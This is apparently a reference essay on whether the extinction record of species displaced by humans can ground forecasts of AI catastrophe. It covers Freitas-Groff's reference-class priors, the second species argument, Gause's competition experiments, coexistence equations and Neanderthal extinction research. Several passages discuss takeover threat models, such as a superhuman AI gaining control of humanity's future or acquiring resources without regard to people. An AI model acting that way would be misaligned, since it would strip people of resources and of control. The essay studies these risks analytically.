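# The Objection That AI Does Not Compete With Humans for an Ecological Niche

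## The objection and the forecast it is aimed at

Some forecasters estimate the danger from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by looking at what happened to other species when a much more capable one arrived, above all when humans did. The niche objection holds that AI does not belong in this comparison. In ecology, a niche is the range of conditions and resources in which a population can maintain itself, and AI does not eat, drink, breathe or breed. Proponents of the objection conclude that AI shares no niche with humans and has no reason to crowd them out of theirs, so the fate of species such as the mammoth is irrelevant. The usual reply is that any agent that keeps expanding needs energy, matter, computing hardware and land, so it will eventually come into conflict with humans over them, whatever it is made of.

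Forecasters use animals as examples because they have little else to count. In December 2025, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave testimony for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. He was asked whether there is a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across the full range of mental work. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell called this very difficult, partly because nobody understands how the systems work, and could not say where the widely quoted figures come from.

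### Why forecasters start from a reference class

A reference class is a set of past events that a forecaster treats as similar to the coming one. The forecaster takes the share of them that ended in a given way as a starting probability, or prior, and then adjusts it for what is different about the new case. For example, to predict when a city's new tram line will open, engineers can add up the time planned for each stage, or they can look at how late the last thirty tram lines were, which seems cruder but usually gives a better estimate.

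Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), applies this method to AI and defends it with the psychology of judgement. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo wrote in 1993 that forecasting from past cases, the "outside view", is much more likely to give a realistic estimate than reasoning from the details of the case, provided people do both with equal skill. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner noted in *Superforecasting* that the best forecasters typically begin with a base rate and then adjust it. Freitas-Groff adds that most people handle probabilities near zero or one badly, and many people would put the probability of human extinction in that range.

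The weak point of this method is the choice of reference class. The arrival of AGI can be classed as an invention, a product launch, an alleged extinction threat or the appearance of a more capable agent, and past events in those classes have turned out very differently. Two people who disagree about AI can keep proposing rival classes indefinitely, which is known as reference-class tennis. Freitas-Groff grants the problem but does not think it ruins the method, because some classes fit better than others and the exercise shows which class a high or low estimate depends on. In his results, that class is other animal species, and the more a forecaster anchors on what humans did to them, the more worried the forecaster should be. An objection that ruled out this class would therefore remove much of the basis for a high estimate.

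### The second species argument

The comparison predates any attempt to quantify it. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version from *Superintelligence*. Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains, so the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. If machines surpassed human brains in general intelligence, humanity's fate would depend on the machines in the same way. Gorillas still exist, and Bostrom's point about dependence would hold even if they were thriving.

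Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that intelligence gives humans power over the world and other species, and that humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence. He concludes that humans face the problem of retaining power, forever, over entities far more powerful than themselves, which he has called the gorilla problem. He uses "power" to mean the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do. The failure he expects is a very competent machine pursuing an objective that its makers specified badly.

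The name "second species argument" comes from Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, who breaks the argument into four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans; those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; their goals will conflict with human ones; and developing such AIs would lead to them gaining control of humanity's future. Ngo argues only that there is a significant chance all four will hold unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it.

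The four claims are about intelligence, goals and control, not food, habitat or a niche. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024) is slightly closer to ecology, since its first premise is that humans usually get their way when they and animals want the same land. The page also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that two species will come into conflict if both want something that only one can have. Altman was referring to the position of dominant species, not to food.

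The argument has well-known gaps unrelated to niches. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not obviously dominated them, and that human supremacy may owe more to culture and accumulated tools than to individual brains. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whom Freitas-Groff quotes, makes a similar point about chimpanzees, which are far cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Both doubts concern the link between intelligence and dominance. Proponents of the niche objection accept that link for the sake of argument and dispute something else.

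### From an analogy to a prior

Freitas-Groff set out to replace the intuition with counts. He believed that nobody had tried this before for superhuman AGI, and he describes the result as rough. He wanted to estimate the chance that superhuman AGI causes human extinction and the share of the resources now available to humans that it would come to control. He gave the most weight in his average to the arrival of a species much more capable than its neighbours (the species class), followed by alleged extinction threats such as asteroids and engineered pandemics. He also counted earlier inventions, existing AI systems, defective products, and the power of governments and corporations, which he found much less informative.

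The species class consists of humans, great apes, primates in general, and mammals that have invaded new ecosystems. He included the invaders because they bring sudden new capabilities, even when they are no smarter than the native species. For humans, he used the share of megafauna (very large animals) that vanished soon after people arrived, and the share of living mammal species that stand to go extinct within a century given their current threat status. He then divided the human figures by eight, the number of great ape species, or by 450, the number of primate species, because to his knowledge no other ape or monkey has driven a species extinct. This allows for the possibility that humans are an outlier. For the invaders, he used the effect of introduced mammals on island birds. Separate figures cover resources: how much land people use, how much of the world's animal biomass consists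 of people and their livestock, and how far wildlife populations have fallen.

Combining this with the other classes gives a prior of between one in ten thousand and one in six for AGI-caused extinction by 2070. Freitas-Groff has no strong view on whether the species figures are too high or too low. He leans towards too low, because absolute intelligence should count as well as relative intelligence, but he notes that humans may get to design AGI, whereas mammoths had no part in designing humans.

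He argues that we should trust evidence from animals partly because the worry about AI already draws on it. The better reason is that most arguments for AI risk are about intelligence as such, so they also yield predictions about clever animals. One example is resource convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will all find it useful to acquire more resources. If that holds for machines, it should also hold for newly intelligent animals, where we can check it.

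He did not use shared niches to choose the cases in his class. In a footnote he observes that some arguments about AGI resemble the ecological principle of competitive exclusion, under which two species that live in the same way cannot coexist. He thinks the principle has little empirical support and that his own class offers some evidence against it. So showing that AI and humans have different niches does not challenge his reasons for choosing his cases.

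One reader raised the opposite objection in the discussion under the forum version of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. The reader suggested that AI's niche is closer to the human niche than the human niche was to that of elephants, so the right comparison is with the other human species alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared. Freitas-Groff had looked into this. Of roughly 18 species in the genus *Homo*, perhaps one died out because of *Homo sapiens*, and climate is the better-supported cause for most of the others. He found the evidence too unclear to support a separate estimate, but because it seemed to resemble the figures for species in general, he gave the species class more weight.

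### The niche objection in premises

The objection comes in several versions. Its common core is this:

1. When one species has brought about the loss of another, it has done so by competing for the same niche or by one of a few other biological routes, such as predation and disease.
2. AI has no biological needs.
3. AI does not reproduce in a habitat that it shares with humans.
4. So the causes behind the species record are absent between AI and humans.
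5. So the species record is no evidence about AI.

The fourth line follows from the first three only if a thing without biological needs cannot use up or spoil what humans live on. A data centre has no biological needs, but it can draw on the same power grid as a hospital. Most of the dispute is about this unstated assumption, though people on both sides tend to argue as if the other premises settled it.

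Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers from McGill, Google and the Université de Montréal, made this objection in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema* in 2023. They reject the idea that more intelligent species "naturally" wipe out less intelligent ones, and deny that intelligence decides such cases. In the Late Devonian, plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere, which scientists believe helped to cause a mass extinction. Three-quarters of all species died out, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. The researchers write that one species causes the extinction of another in one of three ways: by competing with it for resources, by hunting and over-consuming it, or by changing the climate or the other species' niche so that its surroundings become unliveable.

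They find that none of the three applies to AI "as it stands". AI does not compete for resources, because people supply its energy, chips and raw materials. It cannot physically hunt anyone, and if governments began to give it control of weapons of mass destruction, people would have a chance to notice and stop this. People also control its effect on the climate, since its emissions are small compared with those of construction or transport, and people build the data centres.

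The list of routes is sensible, and wider than the word "niche" suggests. Devonian plants made their own food from light, water and air, so they were not rivals of the animals. If they nonetheless helped to kill off most of the species alive at the time, then having different needs does not protect a species, and the essay's best example counts against the narrow version of the objection, in which only a rival for the same niche is dangerous. Richards and colleagues avoid this difficulty by treating environmental change as a separate route, but they then need to argue that AI will not take it. Their argument is that humans are in charge of AI's footprint, which is a claim about control and has little to do with biology.

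The objection describes AI "as it stands" in 2023, but the forecast concerns superhuman AGI over decades, so the description bears on the forecast only if it remains true. Richards and colleagues accept that if every step from mining to chip-making ran without people, a superintelligent AI might decide that humans were a drain on resources, but they expect this to be far off.

Other versions of the objection emphasize different points. Bardi's *The Limits to AIs* (2026) begins with a 1934 experiment in which the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of the single-celled *Paramecium* in one flask with one food supply, and one species died out. Bardi accepts Gause's law but warns that whether it applies depends on what counts as the same niche. He concedes that humans and AIs currently compete for land, but thinks the competition will pass. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past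 Can Teach Us about AI's Future* makes a milder claim: major innovations open new niches without closing all the old ones, as when bacteria survived the evolution of animals and plants. This is a reason to hope for coexistence but a weak basis for a forecast, because any particular old niche could still close.

Another version of the objection appeals to evolution. Natural selection rewards the ability to survive and reproduce, with or without intelligence, and machines have no metabolism of their own, only a fragile supply of power and parts that people maintain. This may be a good reason to think that AI could not outlast its makers, but it fits poorly with the second premise. A machine that stops working without a constant supply of energy and spare parts plainly has needs, so the premise holds only if it is limited to biological needs.

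Some people who fear AI accept that the danger depends on ecological competition. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, a reader recounts how humans displaced every other large-brained ape since the split from the chimpanzee line, and predicts the same fate for humans "if advanced AI becomes ecologically competitive with us". The niche objection in effect denies that AI will meet this condition.

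Freitas-Groff raises a version of this objection to his own argument. He notes that disease, predation and over-harvesting seem to drive the biological cases and might be irrelevant to AGI. He answers that these are all instances of a species expanding into an ecosystem and using it without regard to its neighbours, and that an AGI which used resources without regard to humans would be another instance. He adds that people commonly argue from the human track record and take it to be informative even if the details differ. This doesn't help, since the objection is that those people are wrong. The main answer is better, but a description loose enough to cover both a smallpox outbreak and a cleared forest will cover almost anything. The answer also assumes that the AGI expands, and that it expands into something people need.

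### A claim about words and a claim about causes

People who say that AI is outside the species class can mean two different things, and they often switch between them. One is that AI is not a species. It has no genome or biological ancestors, and talk of its "arrival" among other species is a figure of speech. This is true, but it doesn't change the forecast. Ngo puts "species" in quotation marks. Freitas-Groff could rename his class "arrivals of a much more capable agent" and it would still include every megafaunal extinction, with the same frequencies.

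The other meaning is that whatever killed the species is missing in the case of AI. This does bear on the forecast, because past frequencies are a guide only to the extent that the causes behind them are still at work. Suppose a coal mine with good records of lung disease among its workers hires a bookkeeper. Whether the records help predict the bookkeeper's risk depends on whether the bookkeeper will breathe the dust, not on whether the company classifies the bookkeeper as a mineworker.

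Freitas-Groff's example of island birds supports the same point within the species class. He roughly estimates from a 2004 study that each predatory mammal people introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about half a percentage point, while each introduced herbivore did not raise it at all. A forecaster who considered only that cats and goats are both invasive mammals would miss this difference and give them the same prior.

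So the critics are right to ask about mechanism, and the causal claim deserves a proper test. It can also succeed in part. If AI lacks some of the causes that killed species and shares others, the record loses some of its force and keeps the rest. And complete success would take one class out of the average without showing that the danger is small, since the forecaster would still have the other classes to go on. A judge of the objection has to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

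1. What does it take for two populations to compete, and can one displace another whose niche is quite different?
2. What actually caused the losses after humans arrived, and how much of it depended on a shared niche?
3. Which physical things do AI systems and people both need, and in what quantities?
4. Where AI and people draw on the same land and energy through an economy, who ends up with them?
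5. Does every expanding agent go on needing more, or are there goals that a limited quantity would satisfy?
6. Do AI systems reproduce in any sense that matters here, and how long will they depend on people to keep them running?
7. Would AI find its resources somewhere people are not, such as in space?
8. Given the answers, how much weight should the species class keep, and what does that do to the number?

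## What counts as competing for a niche

Ecologists have used "niche" in at least three senses, and an AI system could share a human niche in one sense but not in another. In 1917 the American zoologist Joseph Grinnell used the word for the surroundings that suit a species. His example was the California thrasher, a bird that feeds on the ground under dense scrub, and whose niche was the climate, cover and food found there. In 1927 the English ecologist Charles Elton used the word for something more like an occupation. He thought the Arctic fox and the spotted hyena had much the same niche, because the fox eats seabird eggs and the remains of seals killed by polar bears, while the hyena eats ostrich eggs and the remains of zebras killed by lions.

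The fox and the hyena fill the same role but never compete, because they live thousands of miles apart. Elton defined a niche by role, so by his definition, software that keeps a company's books has entered the bookkeeper's niche. Grinnell defined a niche by habitat, and the software runs in a server hall, not in the bookkeeper's habitat. Neither definition settles whether anyone will run short of a resource.

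In 1957 G. Evelyn Hutchinson, a zoologist at Yale, defined a species' niche as a region on a graph. Each condition or resource that matters to the species, such as temperature, acidity or the size of its food, has its own axis, and the species can survive only between a lowest and a highest value on each. The region inside all these limits is its fundamental niche, where the species could persist indefinitely. The part it still holds when competitors are present is its realized niche. Two freshwater shrimps in the British Isles seem to show the difference. *Gammarus duebeni* lives in the streams of Ireland and also tolerates brackish water. In most of England, *Gammarus pulex*, a relative that breeds two or three times as fast, occupies the streams, and *G. duebeni* keeps to the brackish water.

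Two populations plotted on a graph with many axes can be far apart on nearly all of them and still coincide on one. Whether that overlap matters depends on how scarce the shared resource is. People and cattle both need oxygen, but neither leaves the other short of it. Gause, in *The Struggle for Existence*, quotes the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who argued that living things find plenty of raw material in air, water and soil, and struggle instead over the usable energy that flows from the hot sun to the cold earth. Gause concluded that an experimenter should look for the "narrow link", the scarce thing that holds down a population's size, which ecologists now call the limiting resource.

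### How one population displaces another

The simplest way for one population to displace another is to use up what it needs, which ecologists call exploitation. The two populations don't have to meet. Cattle that graze a meadow bare in the morning have competed with the deer that arrive in the evening. Interference is more direct, because one population poisons, fights or shuts out the other. Solé, Maull and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Ecosystems*, describe bacteria that make small toxins against their close relatives. Making the toxin slows the producer's own growth, so the producer benefits only if the toxin hurts the relatives more.

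A population can also alter a habitat until another can no longer live there, even if it never attacks the other or eats its food. Gause, in *The Principles of Biocoenology*, recounts an experiment by the Russian biologist Duplakov, who hung glass plates in a lake near Moscow. Within a day *Vorticella*, a single-celled animal that filters food particles from the water, had settled on the glass, and its numbers peaked after about two weeks. Then threadlike green algae grew over the plates and *Vorticella* dwindled. The algae live on light and dissolved minerals, not food particles, but their strands blocked the current that carried those particles to *Vorticella*. This did not happen in the dark, where the algae could not grow. When the algae died off towards autumn, *Vorticella* came back. The Devonian plants that Richards and colleagues mention may have done the same kind of harm by changing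 the atmosphere.

### Gause's experiments with Paramecium

Gause wanted to know whether two species could live together indefinitely on a fixed supply of food. A pond has too many niches to test this in, so he made a habitat with only one. He started each glass tube with 20 *Paramecium aurelia*, 20 *Paramecium caudatum* or 20 of each, and kept it at 26°C. The tube held five cubic centimetres of salt solution and a measured dose of bacteria for food, which could not multiply in the solution. Every day he spun the tube in a centrifuge so that the animals sank, then replaced the liquid and added a new dose of bacteria. Every other day he also rinsed the animals to remove their waste. He removed a tenth of the liquid each day to count the animals in it.

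Each species multiplied and then levelled off when grown alone. In the mixed tubes, *P. aurelia* drove out *P. caudatum* completely. Bardi starts from this experiment.

Gause also worked out when and how *P. aurelia* displaced *P. caudatum*. In a series with a low dose of food, a tube could support 105 units of *P. aurelia* by volume or 64 units of *P. caudatum*, so each unit of *P. caudatum* needed 1.64 times as much food. On the fifth day, a mixed tube held about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. Together they ate as much as 106 units of *P. aurelia* would, so they were using all the available food. *P. caudatum* began to decline only after that point. The daily sample removed a tenth of each species, and *P. aurelia* multiplied faster, so it replaced more than its share of the loss each time and *P. caudatum* gradually declined without being attacked.

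For the first day or two, *P. caudatum* grew better with *P. aurelia* than alone, apparently because the extra animals thinned the bacteria to a healthier density. Anyone who had stopped counting then would have concluded that *P. aurelia* helped it. A lack of conflict while food is plentiful is therefore weak evidence about what will happen later.

The result also depended on the conditions. In later work with two colleagues, Gause found that waste from one particular bacterium in the food had been holding *P. caudatum* back, and that without that bacterium, *P. caudatum* breeds faster than *P. aurelia*. *P. aurelia* tolerates waste better, so which species wins depends on whether breeding speed or tolerance of waste matters more.

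*P. aurelia* did coexist with *Paramecium bursaria* when Gause grew them together on bacteria and yeast. *P. aurelia* fed mainly on the bacteria floating near the top, and *P. bursaria* on the yeast that had settled at the bottom. Either species could live anywhere in the tube, but competition confined each to the part where it fed best. Macmillan's textbook figure *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* shows *P. caudatum* surviving alongside *P. bursaria* in the same way.

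The split between bacteria and yeast may be only part of the explanation. Pritchard, Porter and Montagnes (2016), in *Did Gause Have a Yeast Infection?*, found that neither *P. aurelia* nor *P. caudatum* can grow on yeast, and that stray bacteria must have contaminated Gause's separate predator-prey experiments. *P. bursaria* also gets sugars from green algae that live inside its cell. *Ingredients for protist coexistence* reports that *P. bursaria* coexisted with a competitor that ate the same bacteria, but that one species excluded the other when the experimenters removed the algae. The algae made coexistence possible by giving *P. bursaria* a supply of energy that its competitor could not use.

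### The competition equations

Gause's theory came from the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra and the American Alfred Lotka. Their equations for two competing populations are:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (K₁ − N₁ − α₁₂N₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (K₂ − N₂ − α₂₁N₁) / K₂

The symbols in the upper line mean the following:

- N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and dN₁/dt is the speed at which N₁ is changing.
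- r₁ is the rate at which population 1 would multiply if it had unlimited room.
- K₁ is its carrying capacity, the size at which it levels off when alone.
- α₁₂ is the competition coefficient, which converts members of population 2 into members of population 1. If one member of population 2 takes up as much of population 1's room as three of its own members would, α₁₂ is 3.

The bracket gives the number of places still open to population 1, which stops growing when none are left. The lower line works the same way for population 2.

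The coefficient measures how much room population 2 takes, however it does so. Gause had earlier grown two yeasts in a medium where the alcohol they produced stopped their growth before the food ran out. With air present, one yeast made about 1.25 times as much alcohol per unit of volume as the other. When he used that ratio as the coefficient, the equations matched the growth of the mixture. So the same equations apply whether one population eats another's food or pollutes its surroundings. According to *Integrating metabolic scaling and coexistence theories*, ecologists can derive equations of this family from the conservation of mass and energy. Researchers have also begun to apply ecological models to AI. In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) use them to derive three indicators of risk.

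If population 1 is people and population 2 is AI systems, the niche objection amounts to the claim that α₁₂ is zero. Gause gave zero as the value for species in different niches, but he meant niches so different that neither species affects the other's room to grow. A difference that large has to be shown for each pair of populations.

To see whether two populations can both last, imagine that one has almost disappeared and the other is at full size. If N₁ is tiny and N₂ equals K₂, the bracket for population 1 is roughly K₁ − α₁₂K₂, and population 1 can recover only if this is positive. The same reasoning applies with the roles swapped, so the two coexist stably when

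K₁ > α₁₂K₂ and K₂ > α₂₁K₁.

In other words, each population must hold back its own growth more than it holds back the other's. If only one of the inequalities is true, the population on its left-hand side excludes the other. If both are false, either can win, depending on their starting numbers, as Solé and colleagues explain. Ecologists call the method invasion analysis. According to *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology*, its great advantage is that it does not depend on how closely these equations describe the populations.

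### A small overlap with a growing neighbour

Suppose that population 1 can reach 100 when alone and that each unit of population 2 costs it 0.05 of a place. Population 1 has no effect on population 2 at all. In symbols, K₁ = 100, α₁₂ = 0.05 and α₂₁ = 0. Most people would say that these two hardly share a niche. Population 1 settles where its bracket is zero, which is at

N₁ = 100 − 0.05N₂.

With the coefficient fixed at 0.05, population 1 settles at 95 when population 2 numbers 100, a loss that a field survey might easily miss. Population 1 falls to 50 when population 2 reaches 1,000, and to zero at 2,000. Even with this small overlap, then, population 1 survives only if population 2 stops growing before it reaches 2,000. This matches the coexistence condition, since 100 exceeds 0.05K₂ only if K₂ is below 2,000.

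The damage also comes late. Suppose population 2 doubles every year, starting from 125. The number of animals that population 1 can sustain falls from about 94 to 88, then 75, then 50, then zero. Half of population 1's original capacity is lost in the final year, although the animals would take somewhat longer to die out.

This example leaves a lot out. It holds K₁ fixed, though people can dig wells and build power stations. It holds α₁₂ fixed and positive, though a useful neighbour would have a negative coefficient, as *P. aurelia* briefly did. It also gives population 1 no way to limit population 2. Someone who thinks that AI will leave people enough to live on can appeal to any of these omissions, but their argument would then be about supply, usefulness or control, and it would be equally strong if the AI were biological.

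### What decides the winner

The coefficient α₁₂ represents the harm one population does to another, but not the mechanism. The American ecologist David Tilman added the resource itself to the theory. Algae that need phosphate, for example, multiply as long as the water contains enough for births to exceed deaths, and they use up the phosphate as they multiply. Growth stops at the concentration where births and deaths balance, which Tilman called R∗. If R∗ is 2 units for one species and 5 for another, the first keeps growing after the concentration drops below 5, while the second loses more members than it gains.

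The species that can survive at the lowest level of the limiting resource therefore excludes all the others, even if they are bigger or more aggressive. Ju and DeAngelis (2008), in *The R∗ rule and energy flux in a plant-nutrient ecosystem*, say that the rule has an impressive amount of experimental support, nearly all of it from microbial systems.

Ecologists have disagreed about how strong that support is. In 2005 Miller and colleagues reviewed the experiments and counted eight papers for the rule and five against. *Is There Really Insufficient Support for Tilman's R∗ Concept?* (2007), a reply, re-examined the same 13 papers and counted 12 that agreed with the rule and one that had not met the conditions for a proper test. Brauer, Stomp and Huisman (2012) also cite a competition experiment with land plants in support of Tilman's wider theory. The rule seems sound where one resource is clearly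 limiting and the experiment can run for many generations. There is much less evidence for large, slow-breeding animals.

Peter Chesson, another ecologist, separated two things that people tend to run together when they talk about competition. One is the niche difference, meaning how far each population limits itself more than it limits the other. The other is competitive advantage, which he calls the fitness difference. Two populations coexist when

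ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ.

Here ρ is niche overlap, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, and κ₁/κ₂ is the ratio of the two species' competitive abilities. With an overlap of 0.8, the species can coexist only if neither is more than 1.25 times as good a competitor as the other, while an overlap of 0.1 allows up to a tenfold advantage. *An Experimental Validation Test of Ecological Coexistence Theory to Forecast Extinction* used the coexistence condition to predict the temperature at which one fruit fly species would drive out another. For Gause's *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum*, the feeding coefficients of 1.64 and 0.61 give an overlap of 1, so any competitive advantage was enough for one to drive out the other.

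This matters for the species class because its members were included for their large gap in capability. If greater capability brings greater competitive ability, then the larger the gap, the less overlap it takes for one side to lose. A difference in niche that would let two finch species coexist might not protect finches from loggers.

The overlap figure can mislead on its own. Ecologists calculate it, as in *Environmental context alters plant–soil feedback effects on plant coexistence*, by multiplying the harm each population does to the other, dividing by the product of the harm each does to itself, and taking the square root. In the example above, population 1 does no harm to population 2, so the overlap is zero, which is the greatest possible niche difference. Population 1 still dies out once population 2 reaches 2,000, because the advantage is so one-sided.

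### How well competitive exclusion holds up

Freitas-Groff dismisses competitive exclusion in a footnote as having little empirical support. That is about right for the wild, but it understates the laboratory evidence. The best-known difficulty for the principle is the paradox of the plankton, which Hutchinson raised in 1961. Dozens of species of algae share the same well-mixed water and depend on the same few nutrients, although the principle seems to allow only a handful.

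Part of the answer is that temperature and light in lakes keep changing, which shifts the advantage from one species to another before any of them has time to win. According to the review *Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems*, dividing up resources lets species coexist within the limits of the principle, while variation over time or space can let them coexist beyond those limits. This sort of coexistence requires the advantage to keep shifting, so it offers little protection to a population whose rival is ahead in every season.

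Exclusion is also very hard to prove outside the laboratory. In *The end of the line*, Strotz and Lieberman (2023) set four conditions for attributing an extinction to competition: measurements of the traits that mattered for survival; rivals that overlapped with the loser in place, time and resources; a complete record from start to finish; and no other cause. Few if any fossil groups meet all four, so they studied steam locomotives, for which they had the pulling power of about 16,000 designs.

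From 1829 to 1881, the average pulling power of steam locomotives wandered at random. The first electric tramway of its kind opened in 1881, and after that the average rose steadily as electric trains took over suburban lines and steam locomotives shifted to pulling heavy and fast trains. Cars and diesel engines followed, and by 1964 the major makers had stopped building steam locomotives. Strotz and Lieberman suggest that one group may replace another only when their niches overlap almost completely and the losing group has no new way of life to move into.

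This favours the niche objection, since AI and people overlap much less closely. But it is a lesson from one technology, and the amount of freight was limited, so railways had no reason to keep buying diesels indefinitely. In the example with the coefficient of 0.05, no comparable limit held population 2 back. The case also counts against the objection because locomotives do not eat or breed, yet they still lost out to rivals that took the passengers and freight they depended on.

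A more basic problem is that the objection does not follow from competitive exclusion. Under that principle, populations with the same niche cannot coexist. The objection requires that populations with different niches can coexist, and Duplakov's algae are a counterexample. Doubts about the principle don't show that dissimilar species are safe either, because they concern only whether similar species must push each other out.

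### A test for the objection

A better test is whether the two populations share a limiting resource, however similar or different their bodies are. If farmland is scarce, a car that runs on ethanol made from maize competes with everyone who eats maize. A goldfish competes with its owner for almost nothing, even though its body is far more like a human's than a car's is.

Applying the test to AI starts with something that people need and that is scarce enough to limit them. The next step is to find out whether AI systems use it up, or spoil it as the algae spoiled the current, and how much each additional system takes. We also need to know what would stop the number of systems from growing, and at what point. Multiplying the amount per system by the number of systems gives the loss to people, which they can compare with what they have to spare and what they could add to the supply. If the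 loss is zero, the objection holds for that resource, but showing this requires measurements of electricity, water, land and materials. Knowing that AI has no metabolism is not enough.

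## How species were lost after humans arrived

Few of the species that humans displaced lived much as humans did, so displacement does not require a shared niche. Mammoths grazed, orangutans eat fruit in the treetops, and frogs catch insects. Neanderthals are the best candidate for a species that competed with humans for the same niche, but researchers still disagree about why they died out.

### Neanderthals

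Neanderthals lived in Eurasia for at least 300,000 years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within roughly 5,000 years of the arrival of *Homo sapiens* in Europe. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* sorts the proposed explanations into four groups: small population size, environmental change, competition and interbreeding. These explanations can be combined.

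Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, tried to separate the effects of competition and climate by mapping where Neanderthals and modern humans could each have lived. They used the style of stone tools at carefully dated archaeological sites to decide which group had lived there. They then simulated Europe's climate for three successive phases between about 43,000 and 36,500 years ago, the first fairly mild, the second very cold and the third mild again. For each phase, a program worked out what temperature, rainfall and terrain each group's sites had in common and marked everywhere else in Europe with similar conditions.

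The Neanderthal and modern human maps overlapped broadly in the first two phases. In the last phase, modern humans spread into a wider range of conditions while Neanderthals survived only around the Mediterranean, although the milder climate should have suited them over a much larger area. Banks and colleagues concluded that climate had not driven the Neanderthals out and that competition with modern humans probably had.

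This is an argument by elimination, and its last step depends on only five Neanderthal sites. The map from the cold phase predicted their locations somewhat better than chance, but the difference was not statistically significant. The dates are also a problem, because *A simple analytical model* puts the Neanderthals' disappearance between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago, before the last phase began.

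Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, asked whether a small group of newcomers could displace a larger resident population that was just as intelligent. They used the competition equations but let each population's carrying capacity depend on its level of culture, such as the size of its toolkit. Larger populations invent more, and with better tools they can feed more people. A population can therefore be stable either at a small size with simple tools or at a large size with elaborate ones.

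Popular Archaeology's *Study suggests how modern humans drove Neanderthals to extinction* describes a model in which modern humans with a big enough cultural lead displaced Neanderthals, even when Neanderthals outnumbered them at the start. The number of modern humans needed fell as their lead grew, and fell further when the lead also made them stronger competitors.

A sequel by Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018), *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*, includes the case of two species that differ only in the state they have settled into. Suppose a population levels off at 50 with simple tools and at 100 with elaborate ones, and each member of one species takes up b of the other's places. While both have simple tools, they can coexist at any b below 1. Once one species reaches 100, the other survives only if 50 is greater than 100b, so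 b must be below 0.5. If b were 0.7, the two could coexist before the change, but the species with simple tools would die out after it, even though neither had changed its diet or moved.

When Wakano and colleagues added geography to the model, modern humans could arrive in two waves. In the first, a small number lived among the Neanderthals. The second could follow once modern humans had gained a cultural advantage. The two species coexisted for a long time unless their niches overlapped almost completely.

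Both models show that competition could have removed the Neanderthals, but they can't show that it did, because they include no other way for the two species to affect each other. They also don't specify what form the competition took. Marcus Feldman, one of the modellers, presumes there was a lot of violence and notes that better tools probably meant better weapons (Stanford University, *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers*, 2016).

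Timmermann (2020), in *Simulating Neanderthal extinction*, combined climate, competition and interbreeding in a single model. In it, Neanderthals and modern humans moved across Eurasia as temperature, rainfall and vegetation changed. They competed for the same food, and a few of them interbred. Timmermann could switch each process on or off and compare the outcome with fossils, artefacts and DNA. The IBS Center for Climate Physics, which Timmermann directs, reports that the model produced a realistic extinction only if *Homo sapiens* was much better at exploiting food. Neanderthals had already survived more violent climate swings than those that occurred around the time they vanished.

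The model does not specify where this advantage came from. The institute suggests better hunting, greater resistance to disease or higher fertility. If the advantage was resistance to disease, "competition" is a misleading name for what happened, and the case is weaker evidence about shared niches than it seems.

Some researchers doubt that Neanderthals needed a rival to die out. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) modelled three dangers to any small population: inbreeding, bad luck in births and deaths, and Allee effects, which are the difficulties of low numbers, such as finding a mate. They found that these dangers might have been enough to cause the extinction even if Neanderthals had matched modern humans in intelligence and culture. *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* describes growing agreement that demography was the main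 factor.

The DNA evidence is mixed. *What Killed the Neanderthals?* (Kuta, 2026) reports that Neanderthal numbers shrank when the climate cooled and that most later Neanderthals came from one lineage with very similar DNA. But *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026) describes a study of 27 individuals who lived in Belgium and France between 49,000 and 40,000 years ago. The study found almost no mating between close relatives. Benjamin Peter, one of the researchers, said that this population did not seem to be dying out, though it disappeared soon afterward.

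Recent simulations tend to combine these causes. In *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads*, cold spells greatly reduced the Neanderthals of Spain and Portugal but wiped them out only if they were already fragile. *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026) describes a model of Ice Age Europe in which climate rarely caused their extinction unless the incoming *Homo sapiens* population grew large. ABC Color's *Un estudio vincula la expansión del Homo sapiens con la desaparición neandertal* (2026) reports on what appears to be the same work, by a team led from the University of Cantabria. The team found that links between Neanderthal groups helped them survive environmental change.

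Researchers disagree on how far Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* overlapped. Banks and colleagues found broad overlap, whereas Ancient Origins' *Study Rules Out Climate and Competition as Sole Causes of Neanderthal Extinction* reports models in which the shared territory never exceeded 5% of either species' habitat. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* offers some support for competition over game. In regions where plant growth was poor or unstable, and so could feed fewer grazing animals, Neanderthals vanished before *Homo sapiens* arrived or just afterwards, though *Homo sapiens* can't have caused the disappearances that preceded its arrival.

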